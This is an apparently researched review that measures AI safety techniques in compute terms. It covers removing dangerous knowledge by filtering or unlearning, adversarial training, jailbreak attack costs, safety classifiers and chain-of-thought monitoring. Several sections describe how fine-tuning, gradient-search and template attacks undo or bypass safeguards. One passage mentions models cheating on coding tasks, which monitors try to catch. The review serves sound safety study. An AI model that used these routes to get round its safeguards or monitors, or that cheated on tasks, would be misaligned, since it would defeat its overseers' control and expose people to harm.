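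The results are compute ratios, measured against an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. During that model's training run, the researchers measured its loss on each domain about 100 times and fitted a power law to the results. The compute ratio is then

baseline steps to reach the treated model's loss / baseline steps to reach the baseline's final loss

A ratio of 1 means the treated model is as good as the baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was about halfway through training, a slowdown of 2.

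On children's stories with some topics removed, a GRAM model with 26 million parameters had an average ratio of 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.77 on the removed ones. Models trained separately on filtered data had almost the same ratios, 0.96 and 0.78. The researchers then used realistic material from four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one test, a GRAM model with 200 million parameters had a ratio of 1.11 on retained domains and 0.69 on removed ones.

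A ratio of 0.69 is a slowdown of only about 1.4 times. This doesn't show that GRAM is thousands of times weaker than token filtering, because each sensitive domain supplied only about 0.25% of the training text, which left the baseline with little specialist knowledge for GRAM to remove. The general web text probably also contained some virology, whereas Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens wherever their classifier found them.

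The baselines also differ, because GRAM is compared with checkpoints from a single training run, while the token-filtering study uses compute-optimal models of different sizes. A large model partway through training has used its compute inefficiently, since a smaller model trained to completion could reach the same loss with less. The same GRAM model would therefore have a larger slowdown if it were measured against compute-optimal models. The checkpoints' unfinished learning-rate schedules also introduce error, although dividing by the baseline's own result on the same curve may cancel part of it.

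*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also compares GRAM with data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General ability and knowledge of the one retained domain, virology, stayed close to the baseline. With both methods, the ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models trained on specialist papers mostly learn general features of language, which they could also learn from other text. They think larger models also learn the subject itself, which general text can't teach.

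The evidence is thinner for the largest models, with only one run per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, the researchers also changed how GRAM combines gradients within a batch, and they attribute an unexpected jump in retained virology to this change. At 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed domains barely changed. An ordinary model trained the old way, with nothing removed, scored only 0.76 on the sensitive domains, so a low ratio doesn't always mean that knowledge was removed.

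GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no labels. At 400 million parameters, its ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that treated unlabelled text as harmless. Shilov and colleagues had found a similar tolerance of imperfect labelling in their Spanish experiment.

### Relative and absolute removal

In a post about GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms, so a slowdown that grows with model size doesn't mean that larger models are becoming safer. The slowdown can grow even as the treated models improve, because the untreated models improve faster.

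Suppose that loss on the forget domain follows a power law for untreated and filtered models, and ignore irreducible loss:

untreated: L = a·C^(−α)

filtered: L = b·C^(−β)

The filter works better with scale if β is smaller than α. A filtered model with compute C then has the same loss as an untreated one with compute C_b, where

C_b is proportional to C^(β/α)

C / C_b is proportional to C^(1 − β/α)

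The second line is the slowdown, which grows with C. But C_b also grows if β is above zero. If β is a quarter of α, for instance, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown about 32 times larger. The filtered model also becomes equivalent to an untreated one trained with about three times as much compute as before, so it has more knowledge of the forbidden subject.

The caveat also applies to token filtering, since Rathi and Radford found that filtered models still improve on medical text as compute grows, but more slowly. In the GRAM experiments, training compute rose about 10,000-fold from the smallest model to the largest. If the compute ratio had halved over that range, the equivalent baseline compute would still have risen roughly 5,000-fold.

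A person who wants help with a weapon benefits from what the model knows, regardless of how much more an untreated model would have known. The model's absolute level of capability is therefore a better guide to danger than the slowdown, which better measures how much the technique achieved. Researchers can easily report both. For token removal, they could report a slowdown of about 7,000 and add that the 1.8-billion-parameter model did about as well on medical text as an untreated model with 22 million parameters, if the extrapolation is right.

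Even that comparison holds only for predicting medical text. The larger model has far better general abilities, which could help it use any dangerous facts it still learns. Rathi and Radford suggest that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, in which case the slowdown would eventually stop growing.

### What an attacker has to spend

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts. This may restore the lost knowledge with much less compute than a slowdown of 7,000 suggests. The baseline curve counts the compute for learning everything, including grammar and general reasoning. The filtered model already has those, so an attacker only needs to train it on the missing subject.

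Shilov and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they matched the untreated model's loss on biology. The gradient-masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million biology tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. Slowdowns of 20, 25 and 100 therefore took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to reverse. Including the non-biology half of the mix, the attack on the masked model used about 184 million tokens, or about 5% of the size of the original training set.

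They also tested RMU, an *unlearning* method, meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. RMU fine-tunes the finished model so that forbidden text produces nearly random internal activity. Training on only 13 million biology tokens undid RMU, about a seventh as many as it took to undo gradient masking.

RMU is an especially clear example of how loss can mislead. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it raised the largest model's loss on medical text to 10.73, about three times the loss after token removal. Random guessing among the roughly 100,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 11.5. RMU would look far better than any filter if measured by slowdown, because even a barely trained model has a lower loss on medical text than the model had after RMU. Yet restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model took one-thirteenth as many tokens after RMU as after token removal. The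 knowledge was still in the network, and the loss started to fall steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning.

Among the filters, those with a larger slowdown took an attacker more tokens to undo, but not proportionally more. Token removal had about 230 times the slowdown of document filtering, but undoing it took only about 9 times as many tokens.

Distillation after unlearning more directly separates the slowdown from the difficulty of restoring the knowledge. A developer applies an unlearning method, then trains a new model from scratch to imitate the unlearned model's predictions. The new model copies the behaviour but not the parameters in which the old knowledge was hidden. Rathi and Radford cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which such a model matched one trained only on harmless data. If the imitation is good, both models have about the same loss on the forget domain and so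 the same slowdown, but the knowledge is much harder to restore in the new one.

The drawback is that the developer has to do something close to a second training run. A variant that uses less compute adds noise to the unlearned model's parameters and repairs the damage by distillation, but it needed about 30% of the compute of retraining to get about half the robustness of data filtering. Distillation can also pass on some of the forbidden knowledge, because the unlearned model's predictions may reveal something about the subject even on harmless text.

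How hard it is to restore removed knowledge in an experiment depends on how much effort the researchers put into restoring it. In the GRAM experiments on realistic material, the attacker had about half a million tokens from each removed domain, whatever the model's size. That was about a fifth of the domain's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Larger models recovered less, as the researchers expected with a fixed amount of data, so this isn't evidence that their knowledge would be harder to restore for an attacker whose data grew with the model. In the smaller experiment with children's stories, fine-tuning raised the compute ratio from 0.84 to 0.98 for an unlearning method called MaxEnt, but only from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM.

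O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models.

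This is strong evidence for filtering, although it sets only a lower limit on how much training an attacker would need. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the original training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker with more money or text could train for longer. *Deep Ignorance* used a single model size, so it provides no baseline curve for calculating a comparable slowdown.

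An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of restoring it to the model. The filtered models did well on questions when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passages may not gain much from the model. But for people who need help understanding what they have found, the model's general ability matters more than its slowdown, and these techniques are designed to preserve that ability.

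## Robustness to adversarial inputs: adversarial training compared with scale

Fine-tuning a model to restore removed knowledge requires access to its parameters, but most attackers can only choose its input. An *adversarial input* is one built to make a model fail, such as a spam email with a few odd words added to get it past a filter. *Adversarial training* means finding such inputs, labelling them correctly and training the model on them. On one spam-filtering task, published data imply that adversarial training was worth more than 340 times the pretraining compute. That figure depends heavily on how much compute the attacker is assumed to have.

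### Three amounts of compute

Research on robustness uses compute to measure three different things:

- *Pretraining compute matched* is the compute multiplier, or how many times more pretraining compute an undefended model would need to resist attacks as well as the defended one.
- *Defence compute spent* is what the developer uses for adversarial training, including the search for inputs to train on.
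- *Attack compute required* is what an attacker needs to reach a given success rate.

The compute used for a defence, the increase in the cost of attacks, and the pretraining compute an undefended model would need to be as robust are three different quantities, and none determines the others. For example, a developer might use 0.1% of pretraining compute on a defence that makes attacks 3 times as expensive, while an undefended model might need 20 times the pretraining compute to be as robust.

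### What scale does on its own

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the main study of this question for language models. The researchers mostly tested classifiers, because a classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and checking whether a password matched. The models were Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and models from the Qwen2.5 family. Every Pythia model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to size. Most of the attacks added a short string of tokens, chosen at random or by an automated search, to the end of each input.

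Without adversarial training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's earlier account of the project, reports that on film reviews, the median attack success rate rose at two of the steps to a larger model. On spam, robustness seemed to level off between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. Chance factors, such as the random seed or which of several late pretraining checkpoints the researchers started from, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. A multiplier based on one model of each size could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

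*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that reward models also show no consistent trend in robustness with size. Among versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as size increased.

### What adversarial training adds

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

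Adversarial training used very little compute. On the spam task, attacks that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, they succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but each round took more compute, so the total rose with size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used FAR.AI's published data on eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters to estimate the compute needed to bring attack success on the spam task below 10%. This defence compute grew as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, so defence compute as a share of pretraining compute fell as N^(−0.40), from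 about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The exponent may be too low. FAR.AI gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest in this analysis only about 5, and strengthened the training attacks more slowly for small models, which probably inflated the compute they needed. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the interval for their exponent, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the estimate is too low. The result also depends on the training attack. In Canale's analysis, no model trained only against random strings got below a 10% attack success rate against the stronger search-based attack, however much defence compute it had received.

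### A multiplier for a spam filter

These data give a rough lower bound on the pretraining compute that adversarial training matched. After adversarial training, even the model with 7.6 million parameters got below 10% attack success on spam. The undefended model with 2.6 billion parameters must have been above 10%, because otherwise it would have needed no defence compute, and Canale's analysis gives a positive amount for every run. The larger model used about 340 times as much pretraining compute, so the multiplier is above 340. Adversarial training added only about 0.3% to the small model's compute.

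The baseline barely changes with scale, so even a modest defence could have produced a bound in the hundreds. A point estimate would require undefended models large enough to reach 10%, with several of each size to average out the noise.

The result also depends on how the attacker's budget is set. FAR.AI attacked every model with 128 steps of the same search. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the attacker used about 340 times as much compute on the 2.6-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one. With only the smaller budget, the attacker couldn't have completed a single step against the large model. That model would have looked almost perfectly robust without any defence, and the lower bound of 340 would have disappeared. Allowing equal numbers of steps is the more cautious choice, since a determined attacker can usually buy more compute or practise on a smaller model.

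The multiplier applies only to attacks similar to those used in training. When Howe and colleagues inserted the hostile text a little before the end of the input, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning, so the same adversarial training would have a multiplier close to 1 for that attack.

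### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training for longer in image classifiers, where an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for most people to notice. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%, but the best accuracy under attack was about 71% in 2024.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more compute could raise that figure. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. Their adversarial training attacked every image in ten steps before the network learned from it, which made training about nine times as expensive as usual. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fitted law is

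L = 0.48 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23

where D is the number of training images and L is a loss that combines errors on normal and attacked images. Training compute is about 7,822ND, compared with 6ND for a language model, mainly because this type of network reuses each parameter many times on one image. If the budget is split in the best way between N and D, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.117), so ten times the compute removes about 24% of it.

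The law showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training compute, a multiplier of 1.25, by using a smaller network and more images. With a larger budget, they raised the record to 73.7%. Every model in the study had adversarial training, so the multiplier compares two ways of doing adversarial training and does not measure how much scale would be needed to replace it.

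The fitted law also gives a multiplier for better synthetic images. The study measures image quality by FID, a distance from real images, so lower is better. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the predicted loss is 0.761 with images of FID 2.48 and 0.743 with images of FID 1.65. The irreducible loss for the poorer images is 0.586. The multiplier is therefore

m = ((0.761 − 0.586)/(0.743 − 0.586))^(1/0.117) ≈ 2.5

The multiplier is about 4 at 10²¹ FLOP, because the poorer images have a higher irreducible loss and their loss curve flattens sooner. The multiplier of 2.5 is based on a loss difference of only 0.018.

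### The compute for human-level robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues projected that an image classifier with ten object categories would need about 10³⁰ FLOP to reach human-level robustness, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is roughly 700 million times the 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP their best model used, and far more than any developer is publicly known to have used to train a language model.

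The researchers estimated human performance by having three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. If people would also have been right on every image the model got right, their accuracy would be about 90%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had changed the picture so much that its label no longer fitted. Disagreeing with the label on such an image isn't really a mistake, so a perfect score on this test is neither possible nor desirable.

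The figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is very uncertain because human accuracy is so close to the scaling law's limit of just under 90%. With the published parameters, 88% accuracy takes about 10²⁸ FLOP and 89% takes about 10³¹, so a difference of one percentage point changes the compute estimate about a thousandfold. The projection is good evidence that scaling these methods won't close the gap, but it is a poor estimate of the compute required to do so.

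*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, published at about the same time, also derived scaling laws for image classifiers and reached the conclusion in its title. No one seems to have published a new estimate of the compute needed for human-level robustness since then.

Some later work offers a more promising baseline because it uses milder attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with changes such as overlaid patterns and altered artistic styles. Attack success fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size and by about 3 with each tenfold increase in training images. By the model-size trend, a defence that cut attack success by 13 points would be worth a tenfold increase in size. Converting that increase to compute is harder because the models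 came from many families and the larger ones tended to have more training data.

Developers can also spend compute on defence each time a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found that longer reasoning made small open models more robust, but made them less robust if attackers could see the reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a model that handles images and text gained little robustness from extra reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. The value of extra reasoning may therefore depend on earlier adversarial training.

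### Attack compute as a measure of safety

A model's robustness can be measured by the compute needed to attack it successfully, much as security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers by the effort needed to break them. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute attackers needed to reach a 2% success rate as adversarial training increased. For a model of fixed size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training always less than doubled the compute needed for an attack. Defenders don't necessarily lose, because a developer trains the model once, while an attacker uses compute on every attempt. Larger models also shifted the balance towards defence. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes tested, attacks would eventually require more compute than defence.

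In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared ten chat models by the compute needed to attack them. They used two sets of harmful requests, allowed up to ten attempts per request, and had another model judge whether each attempt worked. One attack searched for text using the target's gradients, another had a language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the one that took the least compute used ready-made templates. They added up the operations for each attack and reported the average number needed to succeed on half of the requests.

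The comparison for Tulu 3, a family with 8 billion parameters, is between the pretrained model and versions from three later stages of training: imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The figures are in trillions of operations.

| Training stage | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59 | 11 | 9 |
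| Imitation | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Robustness peaked after imitation and declined with further alignment training, but attacking the finished model still took about 3 to 8 times as much compute as attacking the pretrained one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers made careful refusals less of a priority. They didn't test either explanation, and the results cover only one family of models.

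Extra safety training also had mixed effects. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with this training took somewhat more compute to break with templates or rewriting than the ordinary version. But gradient search had a 67% success rate against it after ten attempts, compared with 36% against the ordinary version. The researchers think this is because the safety training used only attacks written in natural language. With templates, the compute needed to break the safety-trained version varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

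Attacking a larger model takes more compute even if the model is no better at resisting attacks, because each attempt involves running the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 15-fold increase in size raised the compute needed for gradient search 20-fold, so the attacker needed only modestly more steps. This fits FAR.AI's finding that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes take similar numbers of steps to attack, although larger Pythia models do take more. For Qwen2.5, an increase in attack steps is therefore hard to convert into pretraining compute, because the number of steps barely changes with model size.

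The totals for attacks that use little compute are less reliable. The study's formula includes the judge model's compute in each attack's total, and at the text lengths the study gives, one judgement would take at least 29 trillion operations. Several of the published totals are lower than that, so they probably leave out part of the judge's compute.

An attack may still be practical after a large relative increase in the compute it requires. Even gradient search, which used the most compute of the three methods, took only about one to three minutes on a single graphics processor to make all ten attempts at a request. Requiring 8 times as much compute would deter few people who wanted help with something seriously harmful.

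The compute used by a tested attack is only an upper bound on the compute needed to break a model, because a better attack may need less. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to each model's defences. They cite work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted attacks to 12 recent defences and broke them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported almost no failures. Attackers can also run the compute-heavy search on a small public model and reuse the result on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests without any search on the larger model.

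## Counting what the technique costs: alignment taxes in compute

Adversarial training added only about 0.3% to the compute of the smallest spam filter. That figure doesn't include other drawbacks a safety technique can have, such as making a model worse at useful work, making it more expensive to run, or delaying its release to customers. Some of these drawbacks can be measured in training compute. For others, the natural unit is *inference compute*, the operations a model uses each time it answers.

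### Three kinds of tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike separates three taxes that people often treat as one. A *performance tax* is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned model. A *development tax* is what the developer spends on alignment, including researchers' time, payments to raters and compute. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

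Compute covers only part of the development tax. Human feedback for InstructGPT took about 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, but Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The tax also includes delay, which compute doesn't measure. OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3, and later about three months to align a new model because it could reuse data and code.

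Leike proposes measuring the performance tax in inference compute. Suppose an aligned model scores lower on some task than an unaligned one. The developer can often recover the lost points with best-of-n sampling, generating n answers and keeping the best. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. A model that always needs best-of-2 therefore has a tax of 100%.

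Leike's second example contains a slip. He considers a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks and calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. As a reader pointed out, this counts all the compute for those tasks, including the one answer that the model would have generated anyway. The average compute per task is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

so the tax is 30%.

How large a tax developers can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He is much less worried about AI systems that do alignment research. If the research for a new model would take 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax raises that share to only 11%.

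Best-of-n sampling can't recover every loss in capability. It requires a way to recognise the best answer, and a model that never learned a fact won't reliably produce it, however many samples it generates. Training compute is a better unit for measuring such losses.

### The performance tax in training compute

Suppose a treated model trained with compute C is only as capable as an untreated one trained with C_b. The tax then has two forms:

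compute lost = 1 − C_b/C

extra compute needed = C/C_b − 1

The second form assumes that capability rises with compute at the same rate in treated and untreated models. The two forms give nearly equal values when the tax is small, but a developer who loses 90% of the compute needs 900% more to make up for it. C_b/C is the capability multiplier used in the InstructGPT case, so there is an alignment tax whenever that multiplier is below 1.

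Gradient masking, which confines biology knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete, has a small compute tax on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues report it as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Rounding might explain the difference, since losing 5.4% of the compute is the same as needing 5.7% more. The tax is also hard to measure precisely: if loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.1, a 5% change in compute changes the loss by only 0.5%.

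The tax also depends on the subject. Gradient masking lost 38% of compute on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which would matter a lot to a hospital. The strict data filter's tax on general knowledge was −15%, a gain, but only because other articles replaced the deleted ones. A developer with no interest in safety could get the same benefit by deleting any text that customers don't need.

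Small changes in a method can greatly change its tax. An earlier version of gradient masking, which blocked learning signals more disruptively, finished training with about the same loss as a weakly filtered model had 20% of the way through. This implies that it lost about 80% of the compute. Even the newer version had a larger tax in the experiment with English and Spanish stories, where its English was roughly as good as a filtered model's at 80% of training. If the learning rate was still high at these checkpoints, the true taxes are higher, because finished models would have needed even less compute to match the treated ones.

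Filtering also has a development tax, because searching the training data takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues searched more than 400 million documents for material related to biological threats, which added less than 1% to total compute. They kept the added compute low by first running an ordinary text search for about 6,000 terms. Around 90% of documents passed, and a small language model checked the rest. The filter uses the same compute per token regardless of the size of the model being trained, while training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token. For a model with ten times as many parameters, the same filter would therefore add a tenth as much in percentage terms.

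The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on most general benchmarks. The strongest filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU.

### A tenth of GPT-4's compute

Sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford used to find medical features, also rebuild a model's internal activity from the features they find. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. To measure how much it missed, they replaced the activity at one layer with the rebuilt version and ran the rest of GPT-4 on it. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, that sets the model back about 1.4 years.

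The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which made it look almost perfect. This measure compares the increase in loss from using the reconstructed activity with the increase from setting the layer's activity to zero. Zeroing the layer raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose GPT-4's loss were 2.00 normally and 12.00 with the layer zeroed. An autoencoder that scored 98.2% would then raise the loss to 2.18. If 0.70 of the original loss were reducible and the scaling exponent were 0.1, that increase would be equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute.

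The 90% loss is a performance tax only if the developer runs the model on the rebuilt activity. A developer might do this so that only features people have inspected pass through the layer. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) instead suggests using the features to monitor and steer models. A monitor can read a copy of the activity while GPT-4 keeps using the original, so GPT-4's answers stay the same and the performance tax is zero. The 10% figure then indicates how much a monitor might miss.

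Observation still takes compute, though. In an autoencoder with 16 million features, the part that finds the features needs 16 million weights for every number it reads from the model's activity. GPT-4's dimensions aren't public, but if the layer had 10,000 numbers, that part would have 160 billion weights. Running it on every token would take about as much compute as running another large language model.

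### Models built to be understood

Another approach is to make the model itself easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a quotation with the right quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

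These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. That is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the tax somewhat, for example by fixing a problem that leaves many neurons inactive, but they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still describes the additional compute as substantial.

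They suggest building a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. At 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's original training compute, the largest would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is comparable to today's largest training runs. Better training methods since 2020 should considerably reduce the compute needed.

An option that takes less compute is to keep the ordinary model and train a sparse one alongside it to help interpret it. Gao and colleagues did this with "bridges" that translate activity between the two models at every layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. Customers would still use the ordinary model, so the compute for the sparse one would be a development tax instead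 of a performance tax. A developer could reduce that compute further by training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks conversations and blocks harmful ones. It leaves the main model's abilities intact but uses compute on every conversation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

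A year later, the changes described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had cut the overhead to about 1%. In the table, the overheads for the second and third systems are estimates that apply the reported compute ratios to the original 23.7%. The last column shows how many serious jailbreaks testers found per million queries.

| System | Cost relative to the first system | Overhead | Serious jailbreaks |
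|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 1 | 24% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 1.5 | about 36% | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged conversations | 0.28 | about 7% | 9 |
| Probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | 0.04 | about 1% | 5 |

The final overhead comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and was calculated assuming traffic to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used the classifiers with different main models over time, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. The figures in the last column are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 jailbreaks respectively. The newer systems look better than the first, but those counts are too small to rank the newer ones.

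Most of the saving came from checking easy cases cheaply. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless conversations that go on to the second stage. In the third system in the table, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and f was about 10%. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of using the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of it.

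To save much more compute, Anthropic had to reduce the amount used by the first stage. It did this with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to activity that the main model has already computed. As an illustration, if a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and a large second-stage classifier uses 25%, the overhead is 2.6% when 10% of conversations go to the second stage and 0.35% when 1% do.

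Refusals can't be included in this calculation, because a customer whose harmless question is blocked can't fix the problem by generating more answers. The classifier may block those too. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and this rate should be reported separately from the compute overhead.

### The monitorability tax

Developers can also monitor the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues studied how well a second model could use this text to detect behavior such as cheating on a coding task. Their score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, and random guessing scores 0.25.

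Researchers trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of 100, then gave all of them the same kind of reinforcement learning. A developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and get similar capability. The smaller model was easier to monitor, presumably because it wrote out more of its reasoning, but it used more inference compute overall.

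OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" both for the additional compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one and for a small loss of capability. These are two measures of the same tradeoff. The loss of capability appears when compute is held fixed, because the larger model could have used the same amount to reason for longer and would have been slightly more capable.

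Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If a model with 20 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well, it uses 3.2 × 10¹⁴, a tax of 60%. The customer may also have to wait longer for the answer, a delay that OpenAI didn't count.

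The monitor needs compute too, and in most of these tests it was GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting. Guan and colleagues also found that asking the model follow-up questions about its answer made the model easier to monitor. A developer can ask these questions only in suspicious cases, so they needn't add much to the average compute used.

The evidence for the trade-off is preliminary. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests covered only mathematics, science and coding, so a small model that keeps up on these may fall behind on less familiar work.

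### Adding one-time and per-use costs

Some techniques cost compute once, during training, while others cost compute every time someone uses the model. To compare them, a developer needs an estimate of how much the model will be used. If a technique adds a share a to training compute and a share b to inference compute, then

overall tax = (a × training + b × inference) / (training + inference)

Training takes 6N operations per token and inference takes 2N, so lifetime inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

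Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If customers use it for 60 trillion tokens before the developer retires it, inference takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁵.

| Technique | Additional compute (FLOP) | Overall tax |
|---|---|---|
| 6% more training | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Classifier with 24% overhead | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
| Classifier with 1% overhead | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.7% |

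The 6% training tax adds more compute than the classifier with a 1% inference overhead until lifetime inference reaches six times training compute, or 180 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, the classifier adds more.

The first row assumes that the developer uses all the additional training compute to train on more text. Compute-optimal training would split it between text and model size, making the model about 3% larger. Every answer would then take 3% more compute, which would add another 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP over the model's lifetime and double the tax to 4%.

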